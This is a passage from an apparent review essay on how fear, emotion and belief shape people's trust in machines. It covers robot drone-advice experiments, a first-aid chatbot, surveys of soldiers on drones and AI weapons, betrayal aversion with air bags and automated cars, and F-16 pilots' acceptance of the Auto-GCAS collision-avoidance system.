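Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time. That would have been very difficult. If a person is right 55 percent of the time, a robot is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree in 52 percent of trials, or 6.2 out of 12 on average. The random robot agreed six times. Even a person who was right 72 percent of the time would expect only about seven agreements with the same 70 percent robot. The random robot had also agreed with everyone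 in the practice trial, and in the laboratory it turned to look at the pictures as if studying them.

For most of the reversals, then, feeling isn't needed to explain why participants acted on their beliefs. The beliefs were wrong, and the experimenters had encouraged the error. Mistakes in this task are also easier to excuse than those that might happen in the courtyard, where the operator needed to be 90 percent sure before firing, because the experimenters had told participants that wrongly sparing an enemy would kill civilians too. If both errors are equally bad, firing makes sense when a participant is more than 50 percent sure that the target is an enemy.

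It is harder to explain by belief alone why participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. If both errors lead to innocent deaths, the formula doesn't explain the difference. Holbrook and colleagues think it shows reluctance to kill even in a simulation. That reluctance could be a feeling, or a considered view that killing a civilian is worse than failing to protect one. Either way, it made people resist a machine's advice to kill, which gave some protection against a faulty robot.

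People who gave in to the robot also didn't become much surer that they were right. In Experiment 1, their confidence was 48.9 before they reversed their answer and 48.4 afterwards. If these were probabilities, a person who was 49 percent sure of her first answer and believed the robot was 70 percent accurate should have been 71 percent sure of her new one. In Experiment 2, confidence rose only from 50 to 54. Perhaps participants switched because they found it awkward to contradict the robot or preferred to share the responsibility for a death. They may also have used the scale to rate how hard the task felt.

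Holbrook and colleagues argue against such motives because people who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. But they collected these ratings after the task, when someone who had deferred to the robot several times had a reason to think it intelligent. They also say their task was not particularly stressful. Fear is therefore not necessary for people to hand over most disputed decisions to a machine, and the experiment does not show what fear would add.

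### Reassurance at a bleeding mannequin

In a first-aid emergency, a bystander usually knows less than the adviser and has no earlier answer of their own to defend. Grace, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, put 25 untrained people into a cubicle with a mannequin that had a deep shoulder wound, from which a research assistant pumped fake blood by hand. A phone rang, and a chatbot answered as an American emergency call taker. The sessions ran between February and April 2024 and used a system the paper calls ChatGPT-3, set up to speak in fewer than 30 words at a time and always ask a question.

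Trained evaluators scored the treatment from 1 to 5. Only five people covered the right wound, pressed firmly on it and kept up the pressure. Yet trust averaged 18.5 on a scale from 5 to 25. It was about the same among those who succeeded (18.0) as among those who failed (18.6). The nine people with the lowest treatment score reported slightly more trust than the others, averaging 19.2.

With only five successes, the study could reliably detect only differences in trust of about five points or more. Also, nobody told the participants their scores, which is an obvious reason why their trust didn't follow the results. Several believed that the advice had worked, including one who told the researchers so after scoring 2.

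The chatbot's instructions were inconsistent. It told 96 percent of people to apply pressure but only 72 percent to keep applying it. It told about half to move the victim's body and a fifth to use or look for a tourniquet, and Grace and colleagues warn that such measures can do harm when used in the wrong situation. Still, people who failed received much the same instructions as those who succeeded. Among those who failed, the chatbot had told 95 percent to use a cloth and 95 percent to press on the wound. Some of them must have followed good advice badly or not at all. A high trust score therefore doesn't show that they relied on the chatbot too much, and following its basic instructions more completely might have helped them.

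The interviews contain some of the clearest signs of emotion in this research. One woman said that she was very nervous but found the chatbot calm and reassuring. Another said that having it talk to her "feels like someone is here to help". She was the only participant to give it 25 out of 25 for trust, and she received the lowest possible score for her treatment of the bleeding. One person is too few to generalize from, but her case shows that someone can feel reassured by a chatbot and still give poor treatment.

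That chatbot is long out of date, and newer systems change how much trust is reasonable. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* summarises a comparison published in May 2026. Researchers built an AI system called ChatCPR from training materials for emergency dispatchers and tested it on 12 recorded calls in which a dispatcher had coached someone through resuscitation. They scored the instructions against official guidelines.

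| Instructions | Share of basic steps given | Share of advanced steps given |
|---|---|---|
| General AI models, in simulated calls (average) | 90% | 70% |
| Human dispatchers, in recorded calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR, compared on the same recorded calls | 100% | 99% |

The general models, which included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, faced simulated emergencies, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the dispatchers'. The dispatchers had to deal with real callers under stress, often while doing other things. Twelve calls is also a small test for a system whose rare errors could kill. A system that left out a vital step in one of every five calls would still have about a 7 percent chance of making no such error in 12 calls.

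Even so, people who trust ChatCPR no more than they trust a human dispatcher probably trust it too little, at least to give the right steps. The same trust score of 18.5 out of 25 might be too high for the 2024 chatbot and too low for ChatCPR. However, resuscitation is a different task from stopping bleeding, and the comparison tested ChatCPR's instructions without having bystanders carry them out. The mannequin study suggests that this matters, because most participants failed even though nearly all heard the most important instruction. The UC San Diego researchers say the system still needs trials in real conditions.

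### Danger, anxiety and a robot's verdict

None of these experiments varied how frightening the situation was while keeping the machine the same. *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) came closer. In it, 118 students played soldiers checking a convoy's route through a virtual city. At each of 24 stops, they looked at a street for about 20 seconds. A robot they couldn't see then reported by text whether the place was safe or threatening, and why. The students rated the threat, their anxiety, their confidence in the robot's assessment and their willingness to act on its recommendation.

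The calmest streets had new buildings and one suspicious object, while the most dangerous had broken windows, smoke or fire, abandoned packages and angry people. On a five-point scale, average anxiety rose from 1.59 in the calmest streets to 2.63 in the most dangerous. Trust depended on whether the robot's verdict fitted the scene, not simply on the danger. It was about 4 out of 5 when the verdict fitted and about 2.5 when it did not, as when the robot called a riotous street safe.

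Careful reasoning would produce the same pattern. Suppose a student thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a threat in a dilapidated street, and that the robot is right 80 percent of the time. If the robot reports a threat, the chance it is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent. If it reports that the street is safe, the chance is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50 percent. She should therefore trust the robot much more when it reports a threat, even if she feels no anxiety.

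Across the 118 students, average anxiety was unrelated to average trust (r = −.03). With a sample of that size, a true correlation stronger than about ±.2 is unlikely. Students who disliked interacting with robots trusted this one less. Among the 59 students whose robot claimed to read people's emotions and intentions, the link between dislike and lower trust stayed about as strong when Lin and colleagues controlled for anxiety and perceived threat. So their dislike doesn't seem to have lowered trust by making them anxious.

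But averaging trust over all 24 streets could hide an effect of anxiety. The robot gave 12 verdicts of "safe" and 12 of "threat". Suppose an anxious student trusts every warning half a point more than a calm student does, and every all-clear half a point less. Her average trust will be the same as the calm student's, although anxiety has changed all 24 of her ratings. This would matter for a soldier, who would take cover whenever the robot told her to but refuse to advance when it told her the way was clear. Researchers would have to relate anxiety to trust in warnings and all-clears separately, preferably within the same person, to find such an effect.

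The experiment has other limits. Only one calm street received a verdict of "threat" and only one dangerous street received a verdict of "safe", so the results for the starkest mismatches depend on two scenes. The students only said what they would do and did not have to drive down the street.

### What participants assumed about their own safety

Few volunteers expect an experiment to endanger their lives. Wagner reports that participants in the smoke-filled building gave the emergency low scores for realism, though their confusion scores changed noticeably. Someone who suspects that the smoke is fake may follow an unreliable robot out of curiosity, or because she thinks the experimenters want her to. With no real fire, she loses nothing by choosing the wrong exit, so her choice is weak evidence of what she would risk in a real one.

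The same suspicion could make people follow a robot less than they would in a real fire. A person who feels no urgency has time to look for an exit sign and needs less help. Because the bias could go either way, researchers can't correct for it by assuming that real evacuees would follow a robot, say, 70 percent of the time rather than 95.

In their report on the maze, Robinette, Howard and Wagner described the difficulty of putting people at risk, and making them believe in the risk, while keeping them from harm. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* calls experiments in actual emergencies impractical. Wagner's group has turned to virtual reality to make evacuations feel more threatening (*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2022), but participants still know they can take the headset off.

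A 2017 experiment by Booth and colleagues, summarised in Wagner's slides, avoided part of the problem by not telling people that they were in it. A robot asked students, who had recently received security warnings, to let it through the secure door of their building. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80 percent opened the door. Fifteen students said afterwards that they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

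These students can't have counted on an experimenter to protect them, but they may have counted on the university, since a robot on a campus presumably belongs to someone who is responsible for it. A soldier who meets an unfamiliar robot in a captured building can't assume that.

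## Surveys and hypothetical choices of soldiers, patients and the public

Researchers can ask soldiers who have been in mortal danger which machine they would want, and can ask patients and drivers to choose between hypothetical risks. These questions concern serious situations, but respondents face no consequences for answering badly.

### Air controllers and the "warm fuzzy"

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes a survey of about 450 American troops who direct air strikes from the ground or help direct them. Between 2014 and early 2015, they said whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or an armed drone flown remotely by a human pilot in various hypothetical missions.

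In the survey, 63 percent of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft for missions with a high risk to both aircrew and ground troops, according to the researchers' first article, as quoted by Askonas and Howard (2018) in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*. The preference was strongest when the enemy was close and a strike could easily hit friendly forces. Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, quote a figure of almost 90 percent for those missions.

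Macdonald and Schneider used "warm fuzzy" for the comfort troops felt with a crewed aircraft overhead. Some troops pictured drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional tie to the people below, and they wanted a pilot who had something to lose. In interviews, controllers preferred one crewed A-10, a ground-attack jet, to ten remotely piloted ones. The weapons would have been the same, so firepower can't explain this preference, but worries about the radio link might.

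The researchers distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. This "trust" is closer to what Lee and See call an intention to rely.

Askonas and Howard, who had himself directed air strikes in Iraq, replied that the "warm fuzzy" is a trained instinct for judging a pilot known only by radio, not an emotion. They suspected that most of the troops had rarely worked with drones. They knew of only one documented case of a drone hitting American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft, though there were also more crewed aircraft.

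Macdonald and Schneider tested whether experience with drones affected troops' support for them. Troops who had controlled armed drones in combat did not differ significantly from the rest. Support was twice as high among those who had more contact than average with drone crews, but this difference wasn't significant either (*p* = .11). These tests are weak because few of the troops knew drones well, so more experience might still have changed their minds. On average, 20 percent of the aircraft they had controlled were drones, and they had met the drone's crew beforehand 6 percent of the time.

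Anderson and colleagues, several of whom flew armed drones, objected that the sample included observers who are not certified to control air strikes. About half of the Marine controllers belong to the crews of piloted aircraft, so they may favour those aircraft. The survey's researchers had also found people by asking each respondent to suggest others, which tends to recruit friends who think alike.

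They also cited the battle for the Libyan city of Sirte, where more than 70 percent of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to risk injuring them. This shows that troops were willing to use drones at close quarters, but not that they preferred them to crewed aircraft. Suppose Reapers made 100 strikes, 70 of them danger close, while crewed aircraft made 630 danger-close strikes. Controllers would then have chosen crewed aircraft for nine in ten danger-close strikes, the same proportion as in the survey. Even the actual proportion would depend on which aircraft were overhead and how large their bombs were, as well as on what controllers wanted.

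If controllers did distrust drones in 2014, they may have had good reason. Anderson and colleagues report that since 2001, Predator drones had received less than 4 percent as much training time per flight hour as fighters. They believed better training had since solved the problem. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) likewise predicted that troops would learn to trust drones.

Macdonald and Schneider answered that emotional responses to weapons are not irrational, because they help people process information and make decisions in the confusion of war. However, they did not examine whether the troops' opinions of drones were accurate, so their survey can't show whether the "warm fuzzy" led to better or worse choices. The survey is also mainly evidence about the pilot's distance from the fighting, because the troops were comparing two human pilots, one of whom shared their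 danger. They might have judged an aircraft with no pilot quite differently.

### What officers say they want from an AI weapon

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an army officer and professor, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at two American war colleges about AI weapons and other military AI. He writes in an article for the Modern War Institute that each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary system in a war against a powerful opponent. The system's features varied at random, including whether it was lethal, whether humans supervised it and how often it misidentified targets. The officers rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5.

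The officers trusted a system more if it gathered intelligence than if it killed, and more if humans supervised it. Trust also rose if the system was precise, protected civilians or friendly forces, contributed to the mission or complied with international law. It fell sharply for systems that carried out lethal strikes on their own. Weak oversight lowered trust even when officers read that China or Russia was adopting similar systems.

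Because the features varied at random, the experiment is good evidence that they caused the differences in stated trust. It is weaker evidence about emotion, because an officer who dreaded killing civilians could give the same ratings as one who coolly counted their deaths. One officer described a rule based on numbers, rejecting any system that might kill a thousand or more civilians to save a couple of soldiers, but said they would accept civilian deaths if at least as many American soldiers survived because of them.

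Lushenko then surveyed nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept frequent misidentification if a system contributed a lot to the mission. He attributes this to a generational difference, but cadets also have less command experience, and some may become more cautious once they have it. Neither sample was representative.

An officer's stated standards may also fail to predict what she would do when a machine contradicts her. The students in Holbrook's drone task knew that the robot could make mistakes, yet they reversed most of the identifications it disputed. They weren't officers, so the comparison is loose. But a drone operator with six seconds may consider only the system's verdict and not its error rate, which Lushenko's officers had time to consider.

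### Devices that might kill the people they protect

People are especially averse to being harmed by something that is supposed to protect them. Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, studied this form of betrayal aversion by offering people a choice between two cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2 percent chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1 percent chance, plus a 0.01 percent chance of being killed by the force of the air bag opening.

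Newsday reported that most people chose the first car, even though it is nearly twice as dangerous. When the experimenters blamed the extra risk on something other than the air bag, most people chose the second car.

We can work out how much worse a death from the air bag would have to be for the first choice to make sense. Let *w* be the badness of such a death compared with that of an ordinary death in the crash. The first car is the better choice only if

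$$2 < 1 + 0.01w$$

which means that *w* must be greater than 100. It is hard to believe that most people would rate one way of dying in a crash as a hundred times worse than another. More likely, many of them did no such calculation and rejected the second car as soon as they read that its air bag could kill.

Koehler and Gershoff attribute the choice of the less safe option to emotion. In their five studies, people picked the safer option more often when positive images or graphs of the risks dampened their emotional response. According to Time, people also objected more to an air bag that killed by opening than to one that killed by staying shut. An air bag that stays shut is closer to a broken lift, which the philosophical paper *In AI We Trust* gives as an example of something that doesn't make people feel betrayed.

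Some of these results have other explanations. A graph may calm people, but it also helps them understand that 0.01 percent is tiny. And someone might reasonably suspect that a company whose air bags kill people has made other mistakes. But this suspicion can't easily explain why people were more likely to pick the safer car when choosing for someone else, since they knew the same things about the car, its maker and the risk. Choosing for another person probably made the thought of the air bag less upsetting, though it may also have made people feel they would have to justify their choice.

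People seem to differ in how strongly they react to betrayal. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015) had 56 students choose between a guaranteed 10 dollars and a gamble that could pay more or less. The gamble's result depended on another student's decision in one version and on chance in the other. About 45 percent of the students demanded better odds when a person decided, 23 percent demanded the same odds in both versions, and 32 percent demanded better odds when the result was left to chance. If betrayal made no difference and students were just inconsistent, the first and last groups would still differ in size by at least this much more than a third of the time. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) provides better evidence of an average effect. It found that people in six countries generally demanded better odds from a person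 than from chance.

The same reaction could affect the choice of a medical machine. In an invented case, an army hospital can have either nurses or an automatic pump give drugs to 10,000 badly wounded soldiers. With the nurses, 150 will die. With the pump, 90 will die of their wounds, and another 10 who would have lived will die of overdoses the pump gives them. The pump therefore prevents 60 deaths and causes 10, saving 50 lives overall. Someone who still preferred the nurses would have to consider a death caused by the pump more than six times as bad as any other.

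### Automated cars, advisers and medicine

Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020), in *Death by automation*, measured this kind of weight for self-driving cars. They asked Dutch adults to choose between transport policies for 2045 that differed in travel times and in the number of people killed by conventional cars, by faults in automated cars, and by misuse of automated cars, including hacking. From these choices, they estimated how many deaths from conventional cars people treated as equivalent to one death of each other kind.

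One group of 197 people read that automated cars currently killed nobody in the Netherlands and that conventional cars killed 600 people a year. A second group of about the same size read an expert's forecast in which automated cars already killed over a hundred people a year.

| Cause of death | Weight when automated cars currently kill nobody | Weight after the expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
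| Technical fault in an automated car | 1.54 | 1.12 (not significantly different from 1) |
| Deliberate misuse of an automated car | 2.22 | 1.71 |

These weights are far below 100, so someone who applied them to the invented pump would easily choose it. At a weight of 1.54, people would find automated cars as acceptable as human drivers if the cars caused about 35 percent fewer deaths. Another study asked people directly what risk they would accept, and found that automated cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Perhaps people state a stricter standard than they apply when they have to give up something else.

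The forecast's effect suggests that part of the extra weight comes from novelty. Ten deaths stand out more when the usual number is zero than when it is 600. If so, people may mind deaths caused by automated cars less as the cars become more common. But about 41 percent of the second group said they had not considered the forecast. Everyone was also choosing a policy for the whole country, and someone deciding whether to put her own child in a driverless taxi might give much more weight to a death caused by the machine.

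Betrayal is only one possible reason for giving these deaths extra weight. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a law review article, lists others, including a preference for natural things, heavy news coverage of crashes and hostility to corporations. It also describes a driving simulator experiment in which people in an automated car blamed their own vehicle for a crash that another car plainly caused. But *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports that people did not always hold machines to a higher standard. Blame depended on what they thought machines and humans could do, and in one accident they blamed the human more.

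Fear of self-driving cars has also changed quickly. The law review article cites surveys by the American motoring organisation AAA in which the share of drivers afraid to ride in one fell from 78 to 63 percent in a year. But by March 2019, AAA was reporting that three in four Americans were afraid. A single survey can be a poor guide to what people will accept a few years later.

Aversion to betrayal can make people more willing to rely on an algorithm than on a human for financial advice. *Till Tech Do Us Part* reports an experimental market in which investors faced the same risk of betrayal from a human adviser and an algorithm. That risk made people less willing to delegate to the human, and they earned 20 percent less as a result, but they showed no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm. Similarly, *Trust Games and Beyond* describes an experiment in which people took a risk 63 percent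 of the time when a computer generated the response at random and 49 percent of the time when a person had chosen it, though it also cites a study with contrary results.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the air-bag studies. An air bag's only purpose is to protect people, and it violates that purpose when it kills someone. People may think of a financial algorithm as a tool that sometimes loses money. A medical AI system could provoke either response, depending on whether patients see it as a protector or as a tool their doctor uses.

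The closest medical evidence comes from research on vaccines. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a survey of 888 Americans in which over a third were averse to betrayal by a vaccine, and this aversion reduced acceptance by 8 to 26 percent, depending on the kind of betrayal. A 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, cited in the law review article, found that patients were more likely to follow a recommendation from a doctor than from a computer program, and trusted the doctor more. The programs people knew in 2006 were much weaker than current AI systems, so patients might now answer differently even if their feelings about computers had not changed.

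Doctors can also have preferences unrelated to performance. The same article reports a survey in which obstetricians and gynaecologists compared a natural and a synthetic hormone treatment that the researchers described as identical. Two-thirds had no preference, but 31 percent preferred the natural one and 3 percent the synthetic one. A clinician might likewise prefer human advice to identical advice from a machine, although a choice between hormones is at best indirect evidence of that.

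### Feelings and intentions in the same questionnaire

Surveys from 2026 have tried to measure where emotion fits between a person's judgement of a system and the decision to rely on it. In *Do emotions matter in AI?*, Babiker, Almourad and colleagues surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 in Arab Gulf countries. Each person read four scenarios that combined low or high AI autonomy with low or high stakes, then rated the risk, their emotional response and their trust.

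Babiker and colleagues found that people who saw more risk trusted the system less and felt less positive about it, and that both associations were stronger when the stakes were higher. In most scenarios, emotional response statistically accounted for part of the link between perceived risk and trust. Among British participants, it accounted for all of the link when the system had little autonomy and the stakes were low. The researchers conclude that emotion significantly influences trust alongside judgement.

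Rehman (2026) surveyed 345 university-educated adults who had used automated decision aids. In his model, judgements of a system's accuracy, speed and ease of use contribute to affective trust, which strongly predicts the intention to rely on the system. Taken literally, this would mean that good performance leads people to rely on a machine largely through their feelings about it.

The data can't establish that order, any more than Avetisyan and colleagues' analysis could show that anxiety lowered trust. Someone who enjoys new technology may give high marks to every question about an AI system, and someone in a hurry may tick the same column all the way down. Suppose a survey measures how safe people think a system is, how they feel about it and how much they trust it. If a general liking for technology accounts for 40 percent of the variation in each answer, and the three are otherwise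 unrelated, every pair will correlate at *r* = .4. A mediation analysis that places feeling between safety and trust will then attribute to feeling a share of

$$\frac{r}{1+r} = \frac{0.4}{1.4} \approx 0.29$$

of the link. If the researcher places trust between safety and feeling instead, the analysis will attribute 29 percent of that link to trust. With about 320 people, both results would be highly significant, and both would be wrong about the cause.

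For a similar reason, the British result for the low-stakes scenario is poor evidence that emotion matters more when the stakes are low. "Full mediation" usually means that no significant link remains between risk and trust after the analysis allows for emotion. But the link was weakest in that scenario even before the analysis allowed for emotion, so whatever remained could easily have been too small to detect.

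Babiker and colleagues controlled the scenarios, so their survey is better evidence that raising the stakes strengthens the association between risk and trust. They did not control how people felt about each scenario. Rehman's study is also open to Legood and colleagues' objection that questions on "affective trust" are mostly about beliefs.

Questionnaire answers also predict each other far better than they predict behaviour. In *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, attitudes explained between 78 and 82 percent of the variation in people's stated support for self-driving cars and their intention to adopt them. Perceived risks, perceived benefits and feelings together contributed the most. In Yu's analysis of AI studies, stated trust accounted for only about 7 percent of the differences in behaviour. The first figure draws on many attitudes and the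 second on trust alone, but much of the gap probably arises because intentions were also measured by questionnaire. A stronger study would record people's feelings about a system and then count, weeks later, how often they followed its advice.

### Bias or a reasonable demand

Many people in these surveys want a human in control even where a machine might do better. One interpretation is that their feelings lead to avoidable deaths. About 40,200 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated cars replaced all others and were only 10 percent safer, they would prevent about 4,000 deaths a year at that rate. If the public insisted on waiting for cars four or five times as safe, those deaths would continue each year until such cars arrived.

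The other interpretation is that people want things a death rate does not measure. One of Lushenko's officers wanted accuracy above 95 percent from a strike system if no human could be held accountable for it. Accountability has a practical use, since someone who may be punished for a wrongful death has a reason to prevent the next one. It is also a matter of justice for the people harmed, which a more accurate machine does not provide.

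The case for shared risk is weaker. A pilot overhead may take more care because he is in danger too, but danger can also keep him away. One controller told Macdonald and Schneider that frightened aircrew don't come. Askonas and Howard point out that remote pilots can ignore threats to the aircraft when troops need help. They also note that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress and depression at least as often as other pilots, so distance evidently doesn't stop them caring. A remote pilot may therefore be enough for troops who mainly want someone who cares about them, but a fully autonomous aircraft would not be.

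Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, suggest that it may be reasonable to avoid safety products that could betray their users. People may also have grounds to doubt the risks they are told about. If the hypothetical pump killed 70 soldiers in 10,000 instead of 10, total deaths would be 160 and the nurses would be the safer choice. Even at that higher rate, a trial with 200 patients would have about a one in four chance of producing no overdose deaths. A soldier could therefore be right to distrust the pump after such a trial, regardless of his feelings about machines.

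If the figures are sound, choosing human control means accepting a higher risk of death. A patient who accepts a slightly higher risk so that a nurse will look after him can't be proved wrong by arithmetic. A weight of 100 is much harder to defend, particularly when people abandon it after seeing a graph or when someone else's life is at stake. A commander who rejects the pump because it makes him uneasy puts the wounded at risk rather than himself, and 50 more of them would die.

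## Field studies of fighter pilots and bomb-disposal teams

Researchers have interviewed fighter pilots and bomb-disposal technicians, who, unlike people asked to imagine a machine in a survey, have worked with real machines that could save their lives or fail them. Many F-16 pilots disliked the idea of a system that takes the controls from them when a crash is imminent, while many technicians grew fond of the robots they drove up to bombs. If such feelings strongly affected reliance, we would expect the pilots to have switched their system off and the technicians to have kept their robots away from danger.

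### How Auto-GCAS decides to take control

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, have passed out in a hard turn or are concentrating on something else. The US Air Force calls this controlled flight into terrain. Weber, writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory in September 2024, attributed 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is software that prevents these crashes by briefly taking control of the aircraft.

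In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) describe how an automatic system prevents aircraft from colliding with the ground. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. The software projects the aircraft's path over the map, builds a profile of the ground nearby and compares the two. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

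Earlier systems only gave warnings. They produced so many false alarms that pilots turned them off, and no warning can help an unconscious pilot. A study in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed even though numerous warning systems had been added.

The hardest design problem was when to act. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, and a simple calculation shows why that works badly. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 500 knots (*v* = 257 metres per second) at an angle *γ* below the horizontal, with its wings already level. If it pulls up at a steady 5 g without changing speed, the height it loses before it levels off is

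$$h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{5-\cos\gamma}{4}$$

where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. That comes to about 26 metres from a 10-degree dive and about 790 metres from a 60-degree dive. A height limit that is safe for the steep dive would interrupt all low flying, and one that permits low flying would come much too late in the steep dive.

The engineers used time instead. In flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground under various conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety at that point. The ratings helped show whether the pilots had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. In the two dives above, the system could therefore take over at about 93 metres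 and 1,130 metres.

The pilots' anxiety, an integral emotion, thus helped to set the 1.5-second figure in the software. An alert pilot normally pulls up before the system acts, so when it does act, the pilot has probably missed the danger. But the 1.5 seconds must also cover any errors in the map, the sensors and the software's model of the aircraft. If these errors had been larger, the engineers would have had to choose between annoying pilots and sometimes starting the recovery too late.

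### Why pilots resisted it

Auto-GCAS met "fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of ASASI slides for air-safety investigators. Some of the resistance was reasonable. For example, if a pilot would crash without help once in 100,000 flights and the system takes over needlessly once in 10,000, then over 2,000 flights she has about an 18 percent chance of at least one needless intervention and a 2 percent chance that the system will save her. An unwanted pull-up could also spoil an attack or expose her to enemy fire. Her own experience could therefore lead her to dislike the system, even though it was saving lives across the air force.

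The designers took this objection seriously. In order of priority, their three principles were to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions, which was the system's purpose.

Other objections had less to do with how well the system worked. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, found that some people in the Air Force believed these crashes weeded out weak pilots. Nearly every test pilot they interviewed mentioned a colleague who had died this way, yet several described the system as good for their colleagues without saying how it would make their own flying safer. Pride may be useful in a fighter pilot, but it could lead to undertrust here because skill offers little protection once a pilot has passed out.

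Rumours also damaged trust in Auto-GCAS. Some people said it didn't work and pointed to crashes of aircraft that did not have it. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with something else. Even if they were calm, these pilots could have trusted Auto-GCAS too little because they were judging it by that other system.

Resistance from pilots was only one reason Auto-GCAS took 30 years to develop. Work began in 1984, but by 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for it, so the team sought foreign partners and Sweden joined. Koltai and colleagues heard that combat systems often took priority over safety systems, so supporters promoted Auto-GCAS as both. Air Combat Command credits much of the system's approval to a researcher named Mapes, who calculated that each dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft. Because budget decisions also contributed to the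 delay, its length is not a measure of how strongly pilots felt.

### What test pilots said changed their minds

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports on interviews with 15 experimental test pilots, the same group that Koltai and colleagues studied. The pilots trusted the system most of all because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its wings-level pull-up was the manoeuvre they would have used themselves. They could see a recovery coming because two arrowheads on the cockpit display, called chevrons, move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the system takes over.

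The pilots also said that their high opinion of the engineers made them trust the system more before they had flown with it. They were more willing to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 of the program's engineers and interviewed 12. The engineers felt responsible for the test pilots' lives and said that they, too, distrusted any new system until the data showed that it worked.

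Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to mark their first and latest levels of trust on a graph with a diagonal line, along which trust matched the system's capability, and eleven did. Their marks tended to start below the line and end only slightly below it, which the researchers interpret as healthy scepticism. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it appears, because the pilots judged both their own trust and the system's capability. A pilot who badly misjudged the system's capability would still be on the line if his trust matched that misjudgment. The pilots also marked their earlier trust from memory, after they knew how the tests had gone.

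Pilots rated how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale. Sixty-four percent chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS gave the lowest ratings. Experience may have made the others more accepting, but pilots who disliked the system may also have avoided working on it.

Interviews are good evidence of what losing control meant to these pilots and of the order in which they doubted the system, saw it demonstrated and accepted it, but they can't show how much each feature contributed. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't support conclusions about causes and that people who helped develop the system may have been biased in its favour. They suggest a simulator study comparing how low pilots fly when one group has the chevrons and another doesn't.

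Altitude was particularly worth comparing because Auto-GCAS might lead pilots to fly lower. Three of the 15 pilots said the system would change the way people fly, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably with it. Fear of the ground keeps pilots away from it, so a system that reduces this fear may remove some of that protection. Some pilots worried that others would use the chevrons to judge how close they could get. Most pilots who tested the system during development wanted the chevrons off by default, while most who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

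The change in behaviour would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. The designers expected Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98 percent of such crashes. At that rate, pilots would have to get into fatal situations 50 times as often before as many of them died as without it. If the system were off or broken on one flight in ten, crashes would fall to

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.118$$

of their former number, and the dangerous situations would still have to become about 8.5 times as common. Flying lower more comfortably is a form of overtrust if the pilot expects the system always to save him, but it is no reason to do without the system.

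### Pilots who used it in service

Test pilots are used to unfinished machines, so their opinions may not represent those of squadron pilots. The Air Force began putting Auto-GCAS into service on its F-16s in 2014. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes plans for a four-year study of how operational pilots' trust developed, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea.

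In an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, trust in Auto-GCAS was related to the pilots' own characteristics, to what they had learned about the system and to the situation, much as in earlier research on automation. Only about 12 percent had experienced an activation, so the trust of the other 125 or so must have rested largely on training, reputation and other people's accounts. Lee and See warned that reputation can be a poor guide to emergencies, but the best stories about Auto-GCAS describe emergencies.

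*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of the field study. Pilots generally welcomed the system, and the researchers judged that they trusted it appropriately. Their trust grew because the system performed reliably and had saved lives. They also kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware.

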